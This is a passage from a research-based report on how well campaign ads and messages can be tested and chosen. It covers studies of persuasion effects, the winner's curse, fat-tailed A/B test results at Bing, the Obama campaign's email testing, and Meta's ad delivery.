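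Only one of 39 chances for a consistent result produced one. In both 2020 sets, ads that the students rated as "pushier" did more to improve opinions of the candidate, but they weren't consistently better at winning votes. That finding is hard to use because the students barely agreed on which ads were pushy. The corrected agreement score for a single rater is 0.22, compared with more than 0.8 for obvious features such as the messenger's gender. Features that predicted success in downballot races in 2018 did not do so in those races in 2020.

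The main features explain somewhat more when they are combined in one model. According to the corrected figures, they then account for 32% of the variation in effects on vote choice in 2018, 39% in the 2020 downballot races and none in the 2020 presidential race. Hewitt and colleagues say that this isn't a meaningful share, which seems too dismissive of 39%. However, the model was fitted to results that were already known, and it isn't clear that the downballot ads differed in their effects at all. A consultant writing ads for the next election needs patterns that carry over from earlier ones, and the researchers didn't find any.

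These comparisons can't show what would happen if a campaign changed only an ad's tone, because the campaigns chose the features themselves. Campaigns also presumably didn't produce ads that everyone expected to fail, so professionals may know a lot about how to avoid terrible ads and still be unable to rank the competent ones.

Research outside election campaigns has found similar results. Hewitt and colleagues cite a 2021 review in which O'Keefe and Hoeken reanalysed 30 meta-analyses, covering 1,149 studies, of choices such as whether to tell a story or whether to stress gains or losses. The average difference between the two options was typically a correlation of 0.10, meaning the choice explained about 1% of the variation in people's responses. For 28 of the 30 choices, the range of effects expected in the next study included both positive and negative values, so the option that was better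 on average could do worse. With the typical range, from −0.16 to 0.37, that would happen roughly one time in five.

Theorists often argue that such choices work only under the right conditions, so O'Keefe and Hoeken looked at narrower cases, such as satirical humour aimed at an audience with little interest in the subject. In 211 of the 214 combinations of two conditions they examined, the expected range still included both positive and negative effects. The obvious conditions therefore don't help much to predict whether a choice will work, though researchers may not yet have found the ones that matter.

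### The same kind of argument on different issues

Most experiments on rhetoric test one example of a technique, such as a single metaphor about crime, so they can't separate the effect of the technique from the effects of the wording or the issue. *The Variable Persuasiveness of Political Rhetoric* (Blumenau and Lauderdale, 2021) avoided this problem by testing many examples of each technique. Blumenau and Lauderdale picked 12 British policy issues, from fracking to a sugar tax, and 14 kinds of argument, including appeals to expertise, morality and national greatness. For each kind, they wrote or adapted one argument for and one against every policy, 336 in all, drawing on speeches in Parliament where they could.

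In June 2019 YouGov showed pairs of these arguments to 3,317 people and asked which was more persuasive. The researchers then inferred each argument's strength from which arguments it beat and how strong those were, much as chess federations rate players.

Appeals to expertise were the most persuasive arguments on average in the experiment, and personal attacks and metaphors the least. The differences between most of the other kinds were modest, and the researchers estimated only a 53% probability that appeals to expertise really are the strongest. Persuasiveness varied far more among arguments of the same kind than between kinds. Comparisons with other countries produced some of the most persuasive arguments, for nationalising the railways and taxing sugar, but also some of the least persuasive, for wider surveillance powers and closing large shops on Boxing Day. An appeal to national greatness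 worked fairly well against fracking and badly against expanding Heathrow airport. If someone had tested either technique on only one of these issues, their conclusion about it would have depended heavily on which issue they chose.

People's opinions about what is persuasive may be a poor guide to what changes their minds, so Blumenau and Lauderdale ran a second experiment in February 2020 with 6,600 new respondents. Each respondent read a paragraph for a policy and a paragraph against it, then said whether they supported it. Some saw the strongest arguments in favour and the weakest against, and others saw the reverse. Support for the sugar tax was 19 points higher in the first group (interval 13 to 24), and the gap was more than 10 points on five other issues.

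These gaps are much larger than the effects of campaign ads, partly because the design favours large differences. It compares the best of 14 arguments with the worst on both sides at once, uses issues that weren't prominent, and measures people's views immediately. But the experiment shows that a test can find stronger arguments when the type of argument is a poor guide to its strength. Results from the first experiment predicted which issues would show the largest gaps, even though eight months and a general election had passed and the respondents were different. The strong arguments also tended to be strong across ages, education levels and past votes.

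### Asking people to pick the winner

In *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public*, Broockman, Kalla and colleagues (2024) tested whether experienced campaigners can recognise a good message, even if they can't say what makes it good. They asked professionals from campaigns, polling firms and advocacy groups, as well as members of the public, to predict the effects of 172 messages on 21 political issues. The professionals did no better than laypeople, according to Yale University's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade* (2024), and neither group did much better than chance, according to Cosmos' *No-one is good at judging spin*.

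Poor intuition might help explain why political persuasion so often has small effects, according to the abstract quoted in The Democratic Strategist's *Predicting Success of Political Messages Is a Challenge*. For presidential ads, it can be only a small part of the explanation. If the Swayable estimates are right, even the best ad in 40 gained only about 1.5 points in a survey, so campaigns with perfect judgement would still have had small effects.

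Sampling error in tests can also make forecasters look worse than they are. With a spread of 0.34 points in the true effects of presidential ads and a standard error of 1 point per ad, even someone who knew every true effect would pick the higher-scoring of two ads only about 60% of the time, because sampling error would often change which ad scored higher. Forecasters who do little better than chance may therefore know something about which ads work, but a campaign would gain little from asking them if they can't predict better than the public.

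Experts have done better in at least one case. In *Politicizing mask-wearing*, 1,034 academics, practitioners and laypeople predicted how seven messages would affect Americans' willingness to wear masks during the pandemic. Their predictions correlated with the results, and the academics and practitioners were more accurate than the laypeople. But all three groups overestimated the effects, and seven messages are too few to show that experts can generally predict which message will work best.

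The largest of these comparisons measured behaviour instead of opinions. *A 680,000-person megastudy of nudges to encourage vaccination in pharmacies* (2022) reports an experiment in which 689,693 Walmart pharmacy patients received either one of 22 sets of text reminders about flu shots or no reminder. The organisers invited about 100 behavioural scientists to propose designs and chose nine from more than 30 submissions, partly based on how well they expected each to work (Duckworth and Milkman, 2022, *A guide to megastudies*). The pharmacy's records showed who got vaccinated over three months.

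All 22 sets of reminders raised vaccination, by 2 percentage points on average and by between about 1 and 3 points individually. With roughly 30,000 patients per message, the measured effects of 22 equally good messages would span about 1 point by chance, so a good part of the range probably reflects real differences between the messages. The most effective set was a pair of texts, sent three days apart, that told patients a vaccine was "waiting for you". Neither the experts nor the laypeople the researchers asked had expected it to come first.

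### When foresight fails

A test is worth more when its result is hard to predict. If forecasts could explain a share R² of the variance in the ads' true effects, a campaign could use them to choose a draft for free, and a test would add only what the forecasts had missed. The spread left to test for would fall from τ to τ × √(1 − R²). If campaigns had known in advance the features that accounted for 39% of the variation in the 2020 downballot races, 78% of the spread would still have remained, because √0.61 is 0.78. For the 2020 presidential ads, where the features explained nothing, all of it would have remained. A campaign that wants the better draft therefore has to pay for a test, and has to pay again at the next election if the winning features change.

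Campaigns can't avoid the cost of testing by turning each winning message into a rule. *The effects of short messages encouraging prevention behaviors* tested messages urging people to follow health guidelines early in the COVID-19 pandemic. One appealed to reciprocity and seemed to work better than a standard public health message. A repeat of the test about two weeks later, under nearly identical conditions, found no significant effect. The first result may have been luck, or people may have made up their minds in the meantime. Either way, it would have been premature to recommend appeals to reciprocity after the first test.

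Testing companies can make a similar mistake when they look for lessons in their best results. Swayable's *Six Insights for Building Winning Campaigns in 2026* sensibly warns clients against comparing the average performance of ads on different issues, because those averages mostly reflect which ads campaigns chose to test. But the company also argues that the top 10% of ads show that a campaign can persuade voters on any topic. If 100 ads were equally good and each test had a standard error of 2 points, the top ten would still score about 3.5 points above the average by chance. To support its claim, Swayable would need to test those top ads again on new people.

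Some lessons carry over when the next message has almost the same purpose as the last. Duckworth and Milkman report that two further studies confirmed the value of telling patients that a flu or COVID-19 vaccine was theirs or was waiting for them. The pharmacy chain CVS later used that wording as the starting point for an experiment with more than 3.66 million patients. *Megastudy shows that reminders boost vaccination but adding free rides does not* reports only slight variation among the seven kinds of reminder it compared. A vaccine reminder asks people who have often been vaccinated before to do one simple thing, and no opponent is texting them counterarguments. Campaign ads have to work against an opponent's messages and changing news, so an approach that worked in the last election is much less likely to work in the next.

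## How much is gained by testing several messages and running the best

A campaign that can't predict its best ad can test several drafts and air the winner. If the true effects and the sampling errors both follow bell curves, the winner's expected true effect is:

μ + τ × ρ × m(k)

Here μ is the drafts' average effect and τ is the spread of their true effects. The term m(k) is the expected value of the largest of k random draws from a bell curve, in standard deviations above the average. It is 0.56 for two draws, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred.

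The last term, ρ, is the correlation between the drafts' scores and their true effects, and it measures the test's accuracy on a scale from 0 to 1. It equals τ/√(τ² + σ²), where σ is the standard error of each draft's score. A perfect test has a σ of zero and a ρ of 1. If σ is much larger than τ, ρ is close to zero and the winner is little better than a draft picked at random.

The formula follows from the spread of the scores. Their standard deviation is √(τ² + σ²), so the top score should be about m(k) × √(τ² + σ²) above the average. Part of that lead is luck. Azevedo, Mao and colleagues (2020), in *The A/B Testing Problem with Gaussian Priors*, give the standard rule for removing it: take a weighted average of the test result and the average effect of similar ideas, with a weight of τ²/(τ² + σ²), or ρ², on the test result. If sampling error accounts for 80% of the variance in the scores,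 we should expect only 20% of a draft's lead to be real. Multiplying the winner's lead by ρ² leaves τ × ρ × m(k).

### Testing ten presidential ads

The 2020 presidential ads in the Swayable archive had an average effect (μ) of 0.85 percentage points, and the standard deviation of their true effects (τ) was 0.34 points. If effects are normally distributed, the best of ten such ads is expected to be 1.54 standard deviations above the average. Picking that ad with a perfect test would give an expected effect of 0.85 + 0.34 × 1.54, or about 1.37 points, which is 62% more than the average ad's.

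Real tests are much less accurate. Hewitt and colleagues report an average of 717 respondents per presidential ad. To calculate σ, we also need the standard deviation of respondents' answers after adjusting for party, ideology and opinion of Donald Trump. We did not estimate this from the archive, but assume it is 20 points on the 0–100 scale. That would be right if the raw answers had a standard deviation of 45 points and the adjustments explained 80% of the variance.

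The standard error is then 20/√717, or about 0.75 points. The placebo group adds no error to the ranking because all the ads share it. This makes ρ about 0.41, and the winner's expected true effect is 0.85 + 0.34 × 0.41 × 1.54, or about 1.07 points. The campaign gains about 25%, less than half the gain from a perfect test.

The result depends on the assumed 20 points. With 10 points the gain would be 41%, and with 40 points it would be 14%. Uncertainty about τ matters even more. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.14 to 0.50, which corresponds to gains from about 5% to about 50%. The range is wide because τ enters the formula twice. When the drafts differ more, there is more to gain from the best one and it is easier to find, so with a noisy test, doubling τ nearly quadruples the gain.

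Testing may help more in less prominent races. The 2018 ads had an average effect of 2.27 points, with a spread of 1.42 points. Swayable asked its background questions after the ads that year, so the researchers couldn't use the answers to reduce noise. But even if responses had a standard deviation of 40 points, testing ten of those ads on 479 people each would pick one about 59% better than average.

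### Why the winner's score is too high

In the presidential example, the winning ad's true effect is about 1.07 points, but its expected score in the test is 0.85 + 0.82 × 1.54, or about 2.1 points. The campaign would think the ad was two and a half times as persuasive as the average, when it was really about a quarter more persuasive. Statisticians call this overestimate the winner's curse. About 83% of the winner's measured lead over the average is luck.

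The
 winning ad's score tends to exaggerate its true effect, even when every step of the test is sound. Each ad's score is right on average, but the campaign picks the highest one, and an ad is more likely to score highest if random error raised its score. Testing more ads makes the exaggeration worse because there are more chances for a large error.

If every ad had the same number of respondents, correcting the scores for luck would change how much advertising the campaign should buy, but not which ad wins. If an average ad cost $200 per vote, a campaign that took the winning ad's score at face value would expect to pay about $80 per vote, when the true price would be about $160. It might then move money into television from something more useful, such as visits to voters.

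A 2023 marketing article reported that rounding the corners of a website's buttons increased clicks by 55%, based on a randomized test with 919 visits. Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues (2026), in *Power Analysis is Essential*, repeated the comparison on three sites with between 1.9 and 2.9 million users each. The increases were 0.16%, 0.29% and 0.73%, and none was statistically significant.

The original test was too small to detect a realistic improvement. About 7% of visitors clicked on the square version, and with so few visits the rounded version had to beat it by about 3.7 percentage points, a lift of more than 50%, to reach statistical significance. A small true improvement would have needed a great deal of luck to produce a significant result. Before two of the three replications had finished, Kohavi and colleagues polled 87 people who had each worked on more than ten A/B tests. The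 average predicted lift was 0.87%, and the highest was 8.2%.

*Trustworthy A/B Patterns and the Winner’s Curse* (2026) covers eight large replications of web designs that had previously won tests. All eight estimated effects were substantially smaller than originally claimed. Only two were statistically significant in the expected direction, and one was significant in the opposite direction.

A company that has run many tests can correct for this by using its past results to estimate μ and τ, then pulling each new score towards the average. *Overcoming the Winner's Curse*, which used simulations modelled on Amazon's tests, reports that the correction remains valid when the company looks only at the winners, provided its estimate of how ideas vary is right. If it isn't, the corrected scores can still be misleading. A campaign without a long record can test the winner again on new people and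 ignore the first score. The second score will also be noisy, but the campaign won't have picked it for being high.

### More drafts or more respondents?

Each additional draft tested raises the expected effect of the best one, but by less than the draft before it. The table applies the formula to the 2020 presidential ads, with effects in percentage points and the same 20-point assumption for the realistic test.

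| Drafts tested | m(k) | Winner's true effect, perfect test | Winner's true effect, 717 people per draft | Winner's score, 717 people per draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.04 | 0.93 | 1.31 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.37 | 1.07 | 2.11 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.70 | 1.20 | 2.91 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.95 | 1.31 | 3.51 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 2.50 | 1.54 | 4.84 |

If testing always identified the best ad, the best of 100 would have twice the effect of the average ad, and the best of a million roughly three times. Going from 100 ads to a million would thus take 10,000 times as many ads to gain another 0.8 points. Each further improvement takes a far larger search because very good ads are so rare on a bell curve. With 717 people testing each ad, even the winner among a million would not double the average effect, and the test would need 717 million respondents, about twice the population of the United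 States.

Campaigns have a limited number of respondents, so testing more drafts leaves fewer people for each. Suppose a campaign can survey 7,170 people. Testing ten drafts and running the best would gain 0.22 points over the average ad. Testing a hundred, with about 72 people each, would gain only 0.12 points, because the ranking would be mostly noise. The best choice is seven or eight drafts, though anything from five to fifteen does almost as well. With ten times as many respondents, the best number rises to about 20.

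Adding respondents also has diminishing returns. With ten drafts, quadrupling the sample from 717 to 2,868 people per draft raises the gain from 25% to 41%. The gain cannot exceed 62% however many people are surveyed, so a campaign that already tests accurately has to write more drafts to do much better.

### What if a few messages are far better than the rest?

These results depend on message effects following a bell curve, where extreme successes are very rare. Effects four standard deviations above the average are about 700 times rarer than effects two standard deviations above it. Some other distributions have fat tails, so large outliers are much more common.

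In the simplest kind of fat tail, the share of ideas with an effect larger than x is proportional to 1/x^α. α is called the tail coefficient, and a lower α means a fatter tail. Effects twice as large are eight times rarer if α is 3, but only about 2.2 times rarer if α is 1.15.

The shape of the distribution's tail matters little in a small search but a great deal in a large one. Suppose ad effects had the same average and spread as those of the presidential ads but a tail coefficient of 3 (a Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom). A perfect test of 100 ads would find a winner with an effect of about 2 points, compared with 1.7 under a bell curve. With a million ads, the winner's effect would be about 28 points, compared with 2.5. We can't tell from an archive of 617 ads which distribution is closer to the truth for a search of a million, because nobody has tested enough ads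 to see the far end of the distribution.

There is good evidence of fat tails in at least one business. In *A/B Testing with Fat Tails*, Azevedo, Deng and colleagues (2020) used tests from Microsoft's search engine Bing to study how a company should divide its users among experiments. An early version of the paper, *A/B Testing* (2018), describes about 1,500 tests of changes such as new ways to rank or display results, with an average of about 19 million users per test. The main outcome was the percentage of searches in which users found what they wanted, which Bing inferred from their behaviour.

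Most of the changes had almost no effect. The measured effects had a standard deviation of 0.063%, and about half of that could have come from sampling error. But the best change improved the success rate by 1.5%, or 24 standard deviations, which would almost never happen if the effects followed a bell curve. Bing's staff valued a 1% improvement at hundreds of millions of dollars. Azevedo and colleagues estimated a tail coefficient of 1.15 after allowing for sampling error. *Empirical Bayes Estimation of Treatment Effects with Many A/B Tests* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2019) uses a later estimate of 1.31 and cites evidence of fat tails at Facebook and eBay.

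Software faults can produce huge false effects, which would look like a fat tail. Combining tests of promising and unpromising ideas could also make the tail look fatter than it is. The researchers therefore excluded tests that showed signs of technical problems and focused on fairly similar kinds of change. This makes the finding more credible, although one undetected fault among the largest results could still change the estimate considerably.

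The tails also seem to be thinner for the outcomes that matter most to Bing. Two measures of long-run use of the search engine had tail coefficients of about 4 and 3.8. But sampling error alone could account for nearly all the variation in those measures, so the data provide little evidence about how common large successes are.

### How fat tails change the best test

If the true effects of changes follow a bell curve, the correction for luck removes the same fraction of every lead. If the distribution has fat tails, a modest lead is almost certainly luck and should be cut sharply, while a very large one is probably real and should be cut hardly at all. Azevedo and colleagues calculate that if adopting a change at Bing costs the equivalent of a 0.01% improvement, the company should require a result at least 2.4 standard errors above zero. Raising the cost fivefold raises that threshold only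 to 3.6.

Fat tails can also justify testing many ideas on fewer people each. If most of the benefit comes from rare, very large successes, a small test can find them because they stand out even in noisy data. *A/B Testing with Fat Tails* puts the dividing line at a tail coefficient of 3. Below it, the first few users assigned to an idea are the most valuable, and the company should test every idea it has. Above it, a very small test is almost worthless because it can't overturn the company's existing view that a typical idea isn't worth adopting. The researchers estimated that Bing could get about 18% more benefit by testing 20% more ideas with proportionately smaller samples.

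A few large tests aren't always best when effects have thin tails, though. *Optimizing Returns from Experimentation Programs* (2024) considers a company with a very large supply of ideas and 250 million users to divide among its tests. Even if the ideas' effects follow a bell curve, the company would do best to run several orders of magnitude more tests than companies typically run now. Small tests are more valuable when a typical idea has roughly no effect, because the evidence doesn't have to overturn a strong prior view.

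One difference between Bing and a campaign limits both results. A search engine can adopt every change that helps, and the benefits add up, while a campaign with one advertising slot can air only one draft at a time, so its second-best ad adds nothing. That is why, with a fixed number of respondents and a bell curve, the campaign in the earlier example does worse with 100 drafts than with ten.

Azevedo and colleagues warn against applying their estimates to other settings, and political ads differ from search engines. A change to a ranking algorithm can fix a fault that affects millions of searches, but there may be no similarly simple way to get voters who know both candidates to change sides. A persuasive effect also can't exceed the share of people who don't already agree. For competent ads from professional campaigns, the bell curve seems the better guess, but the case for it is much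 weaker when searching over a million messages than when testing ten.

### What a campaign should spend on testing

The gain from testing has to cover its cost. Hewitt and colleagues compared the two in a simulation of a Senate campaign with a media budget of $500,000 to $5 million. They used the prices given earlier: $15,000 to produce an ad, $2.50 per respondent and $200 per vote for an average ad.

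For each budget, the researchers tried different numbers of drafts and respondents and simulated 10,000 experiments for each combination. In each experiment, the drafts had different true effects, and the test measured them with error. The campaign picked the draft with the highest score and spent the rest of its money airing it. The researchers used the chosen ad's true effect to count the votes it would win, then looked for the combination that won the most on average.

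When the spread in the ads' effects was 0.51 times the average effect, the best plan was to spend about 10–13% of the budget on testing, including the cost of producing the drafts. When the spread was twice as large, the best share was 13–17%, and when the ads hardly differed, it was zero. A campaign therefore needs some idea of how much ads vary before it sets a testing budget. If it underestimates the variation, it will test too little and win fewer votes.

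A campaign with $1 million gained 1,581 votes from testing, and one with $5 million gained 15,197. Without testing, they would have won 5,000 and 25,000 votes at $200 each, so testing increased their totals by about 32% and 61%. The average cost per vote fell to about $152 for the smaller campaign and $124 for the larger one.

The winning ads have to be considerably better than this to make up for the money spent on testing instead of airtime. If the $5 million campaign spends 10–13% of its budget on testing, its chosen ad must be about 79–85% more persuasive than the average ad to deliver the extra votes. For the $1 million campaign, the figure is 46–51%.

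The best-of-k formula gives nearly the same answers as the simulations. Suppose the average ad has an effect of 1 percentage point in the survey, the spread is 0.51 points and the 20-point assumption still holds. For $110,000, the smaller campaign could produce five drafts, test each on 2,800 people and win about 6,570 votes, compared with 6,581 in the simulations. For $600,000, the larger one could produce 20 drafts, test each on 6,000 people and win about 40,700 votes, compared with 40,197. These plans are only illustrations, but they show that the simulated gains don't depend on unusually lucky ads.

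The gains depend on the ratio of the spread in ads' effects to their average effect, which was 0.40 for votes in 2020. With the presidential estimates, the same two plans would gain only about 17% and 40%. The simulations also assume that, outside the survey, differences between ads shrink in the same proportion as their average effect.

Broockman claims in *Deep data—and big money—are driving a new era in political advertising* that testing can "easily double" the effectiveness of ad spending, which is more than these results show. Even at $5 million, the largest simulated budget, the gain was 61%. Before subtracting any costs, a perfect test would need about 25 drafts to find one twice as good as the average if the ratio is 0.51, and about 100 if it is 0.40.

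Doubling is more plausible for the largest spenders. A group with $100 million could spend $5 million to produce 100 drafts and test each on 14,000 people. By the formula, its advertising would win about 110% more votes with a ratio of 0.51, and about 80% more with the presidential estimates. But the test would need 1.4 million respondents, nearly three times as many as in the whole Swayable archive, so doubling wouldn't be easy. Broockman may have been comparing a good ad with a bad one. With a ratio of 0.51, an ad one standard deviation above average is three times as persuasive as an ad one standard deviation below. But a campaign that doesn't test should expect to air an average ad, not a bad one.

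### Why testing favours rich campaigns

A draft costs the same to produce and test whether the campaign airs it once or 10,000 times, but the advantage of a better ad grows with every airing. If the total budget is below about $340,000, the campaign would win more votes by producing one ad and spending the rest on airtime. Above that, the $110,000 plan with five drafts would win more, and above about $2.5 million, the $600,000 plan with 20 drafts would win the most.

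A campaign that already has its ads needs a much smaller budget for testing to pay off. Testing ten finished ads on 717 people each would cost about $18,000. With the 25% gain from the presidential example, that would pay off for any budget above about $90,000.

Hewitt and colleagues conclude that testing increases the influence of money in elections. In their simulations, a campaign with $5 million would win 20,000 more votes from its ads than a rival with $1 million if neither tested. If both tested, the richer campaign's advantage would grow to about 33,600 votes. The poorer campaign would still benefit from testing, because it would fall another 1,600 votes behind if only its rival tested.

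The advantage is probably smaller than this in practice, because rich campaigns don't usually air one ad throughout a race. They need different ads for different subjects and audiences, and viewers may tire of seeing the same one. If a campaign tested ten drafts and divided its airtime equally among the top three, those three would average about 1.07 standard deviations above the average draft, compared with 1.54 for the winner alone. That would cut the gain from choosing by nearly a third, while the test would cost the same.

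## A/B tests on websites and advertising platforms

Most of the costs that make testing hard to afford for small television campaigns disappear online. A new subject line doesn't cost $15,000 to produce, and organisations don't have to pay $2.50 for each person who reads it, since the test subjects are people who were already visiting the website. An organisation can run hundreds of tests a year, although they usually measure clicks, sign-ups or donations rather than persuasion.

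### The Obama campaigns

*Obama's $60 million dollar experiment* (Siroker, 2010) describes a test that Barack Obama's campaign ran in December 2007, during the race for the Democratic nomination. The campaign tested the first page visitors saw on its website, which asked them to sign up with an email address. The team combined four buttons with six pictures or videos and showed each of 310,382 visitors one of the 24 combinations at random. Of the visitors who saw the original page, 8.26% signed up, compared with 11.6% of those who saw the best combination, a family photograph with a "Learn More" button. This was a relative increase of 40.6%. The staff had strongly favoured one of the videos, but every video did worse than every picture.

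About 13,000 people saw each combination, so each sign-up rate had a standard error of roughly 0.26 percentage points. If all 24 combinations had been equally good, the highest sign-up rate would have been about half a point above the average by chance. The winner beat the original page by 3.3 points, so most of the gain must have been real.

The $60 million in Siroker's title is an extrapolation. Roughly 10 million people signed up on the page during the campaign, and Siroker calculates that the original page would have produced 2.88 million fewer sign-ups. At an average of $21 in donations per address, those extra sign-ups were worth about $60 million. This assumes that the lift lasted for the rest of the campaign and that nobody would otherwise have improved the page. It also assumes that people who signed up only because of a better photograph gave as much as everyone else. If they gave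 half as much, the figure falls to $30 million. Siroker, the campaign's director of analytics, later helped create Optimizely, which sells A/B testing software. A later book chapter that he helps narrate, O'Reilly's *How A/B Testing Helped Win the White House—Twice*, puts the button's value at $57 million.

Kyle Rush, whose team worked on the 2012 campaign's website, says the campaign ran about 500 A/B tests in 20 months, which raised donation conversions by 49% and sign-up conversions by 161% (mathbabe, *ab testing in politics*, 2015). If all 500 tests had aimed at donations and their gains had compounded, the average gain per test would have been only 0.08%, so most of the tests presumably achieved very little.

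Some of the successes had nothing to do with persuasion. The Obama campaign let donors save their payment details and originally explained that this would make future gifts quicker. When it replaced that explanation with "Now save your payment information", the share of donors who saved their details rose by around 20–30%, according to Econsultancy's *Seven lessons Obama's digital team learned from A/B testing emails*, because donors mistook an optional extra for the next step in the process.

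Bloomberg Businessweek (2012) reports that most of the $690 million Obama raised online came from fundraising emails. Showalter (2013) explains in *What Drives Action Online?* how her digital analytics team chose them. Each national email usually began as four messages, and sometimes six, each with three subject lines. The campaign sent these versions to about 20% of its list, waited an hour and sent the winner to everyone else.

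In one test of 18 versions, the number of donors ranged from 222 to 514 and the money raised from $13,795 to $34,308. If each version went to the same number of people, chance alone would have produced a standard deviation of about 18 donors around the average of 322, but the actual standard deviation was 77. Removing the variation due to chance leaves a standard deviation of about 75, or 23% of the average, so nearly all the variation came from real differences between the versions. The totals raised are a less reliable measure because a few large gifts can change them. The version with the fewest donors raised the third-largest sum.

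Showalter says that the best version raised $2.2 million more than the worst would have, and $1.5 million more than an average one. Scaling up the amounts from the test gives the same first figure but about $1.3 million for the second. The comparison with an average draft is the relevant one, and it still shows a large gain of about 50%, although Showalter probably chose a striking example for her talk.

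Showalter also estimates that testing earned the campaign about $200 million overall. If so, it raised online donations by about 40%, from $490 million to the $690 million that Businessweek reports. She calls the estimate conservative but gives no calculation. Adding up the gains from individual emails would overstate the total if people who gave in response to one day's winning email would otherwise have given the next day. The campaign could have checked this by always sending untested drafts to the same random group of subscribers, then comparing how much that group and the other subscribers had given by election day.

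The winning tricks also became less effective over time. Ugly yellow highlighting brought in more money, so Showalter's team varied which subscribers saw it across three consecutive emails and found that it worked partly because it was new. Mild swearing also worked for a while. The staff bet on which drafts would win and were usually wrong, much like the professionals who tried to predict which political messages would persuade people.

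### How many winning tests are false?

Even very large tests can leave doubt about small differences. Showalter's team tested four wordings of the unsubscribe option in an email, each on about 579,000 people. The number who unsubscribed ranged from 79 to 115 per version. With only two versions, a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in 100. Four versions make six pairs, so the chance of such a gap in at least one pair is closer to one in 20.

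Companies run thousands of tests, but the case studies they publish are mostly successes. Berman and Van den Bulte (2021), in *False Discovery in A/B Testing*, therefore studied 4,964 effects from 2,766 experiments on a commercial testing platform. They estimated that about 70% of the changes had no effect.

A false discovery is a statistically significant result for a change that has no effect. The false discovery rate is the share of significant results that are false discoveries. People often confuse it with the significance level, which is the share of changes with no effect that will produce significant results. If 700 of 1,000 tested changes had no effect, testing at the 5% level would produce 35 false discoveries. If the tests detected half of the 300 real effects, there would be 150 true discoveries, and the false discovery rate would be 35 out of 185, or 19%.

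Berman and Van den Bulte used three methods to estimate the share of statistically significant results that came from changes with no real effect. They estimated 18% to 25% for tests at the 5% significance level and 28% to 37% for tests at the 10% level. They conclude that about one in five changes that pass a test at the 5% level will do nothing when a company adopts them.

They blame false discoveries more on the large number of useless ideas than on weak tests. In the example above, if only 30% of the ideas were useless, the false discovery rate would fall from 19% to about 4%. Tests that detected every real effect would also help, cutting the rate to about 10% even with 70% useless ideas.

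A false discovery may do a company almost no harm if it only replaces one button with another that works equally well. The greater harm is that the company may stop looking for something better. *p-Hacking in A/B Testing* (Berman, Pekelis and colleagues, 2018) estimates this loss at 1.95% in lift, which is larger than about three-quarters of the lifts observed in the study. By that standard, the 40.6% lift on Obama's sign-up page was exceptionally large.

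The same researchers found that about 73% of experimenters stopped a test just when a positive effect reached 90% confidence. A useless change will move ahead and behind by chance as visitors arrive, so someone who keeps checking can stop the test while the change happens to be ahead. Stopping this way raised the false discovery rate among those tests from 33% to 40%.

Berman and Van den Bulte recommend testing several variations in two stages. A campaign could try many subject lines on a small part of its list, then retest the most promising ones on new people before sending the winner to everyone. A campaign that has only an hour to choose an email doesn't have time for this.

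### Upworthy's headlines

The media company Upworthy ran a randomized trial for every article it published. It prepared several "packages", each with a headline and an image, showed them to different visitors at random and counted how many clicked. *The Upworthy Research Archive* (Matias, Munger and colleagues, 2021) made 32,487 of these experiments available to researchers, who can use them to study failures as well as successes.

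After publishing the archive, its creators found that Upworthy's software had probably assigned visitors incorrectly between June 2013 and January 2014. The fault may have affected 7,004 tests, or 22% of the total, according to a correction by Matias and colleagues. If one headline appeared more often to people who were more likely to click on any headline, it could have won without being better. According to the Upworthy Research Archive's *about the archive*, the problem did not materially change the findings of six peer-reviewed studies that had used the data, but its creators still discourage researchers from using data from those months to confirm a theory.

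Banerjee and Urminsky, in *The Language That Drives Engagement*, used thousands of the tests to look for features of wording that affect clicks. They scored headlines with text-analysis software and checked the scores against human judgement. They compared headlines for the same story, because some stories are more interesting than others. But a rewritten headline usually differs from the original in several ways, so it is hard to be sure which feature affected clicks.

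### How a platform chooses who sees an ad

An organisation that tests its own website can randomly decide who sees each version. On Facebook or Instagram, the delivery algorithm makes much of that decision. *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments* (Burtch, Moakler and colleagues, 2025) describes how this works at Meta, which owns both platforms.

The advertiser supplies an ad, a budget, a bid and a target audience, such as women over 30 in Ohio. It also picks an objective, such as reaching as many people as possible or getting purchases. Each time someone in the audience could see an ad, Meta holds an auction among all the advertisers trying to reach that person.

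Meta combines each advertiser's bid with a machine-learning prediction of how likely the user is to do what the advertiser wants and a measure of the ad's quality, so the highest bid doesn't always win. Suppose a shoe shop and a bank would each pay $20 for a new customer. If Meta predicts that a user has a 1% chance of buying the shoes and a 0.2% chance of opening an account, showing that user an ad is worth 20 cents to the shop and 4 cents to the bank. In this simplified auction, the shoe ad wins. For a different user, the bank might win with the same bid.

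The predictions improve as Meta learns who buys. Many advertisers put tracking code called a pixel on their websites, which notifies Meta when a visitor looks at a product or makes a purchase. According to the Becker Friedman Institute's *Estimating the Value of Offsite Data to Advertisers on Meta*, if you buy a pair of shoes, another user the algorithm classes as similar to you may see the shoe ad.

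### What better delivery is worth

In *Estimating the Value of Offsite Tracking Data to Advertisers*, Wernerfelt, Tuchman and colleagues (2025) measured the value of data from outside the platform. Their randomized experiment covered more than 70,000 advertisers on Facebook and Instagram. They estimated how many additional customers each campaign normally produced, and how many it would produce if Meta could not use outside data to optimize delivery.

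The typical advertiser paid $38.16 for each additional customer, and the researchers estimate that this would rise 31%, to $49.93, without the outside data. Wernerfelt and colleagues also found that advertisers gained more long-term customers per dollar with the data, and that the data were especially valuable to small advertisers. An earlier draft, *Estimating the Value of Offsite Data to Advertisers on Meta*, put the cost increase at 37%.

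The study counts only customers whom the ads added, so it avoids the error made with eBay's search ads, which were credited with sales to people who would have bought anyway. One of its four authors works at Meta, which has an interest in showing that the data are valuable. The 31% is the benefit of one source of information, not of the whole delivery algorithm, because Meta could still use what people did on its own platforms.

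The gain is similar to the roughly 25% a campaign could expect from testing ten presidential ads in a survey. The two gains could in principle add up, since one comes from a better message and the other from a better audience.

Meta's system is much better suited to selling products than to changing votes. Its tracking pixel can record a purchase but not a vote, so a political campaign has to optimize for something else, such as reach, clicks or donations. If it chooses clicks or donations, the algorithm will show the ads to people likely to click or donate, who may already support the candidate.

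### When a test compares audiences

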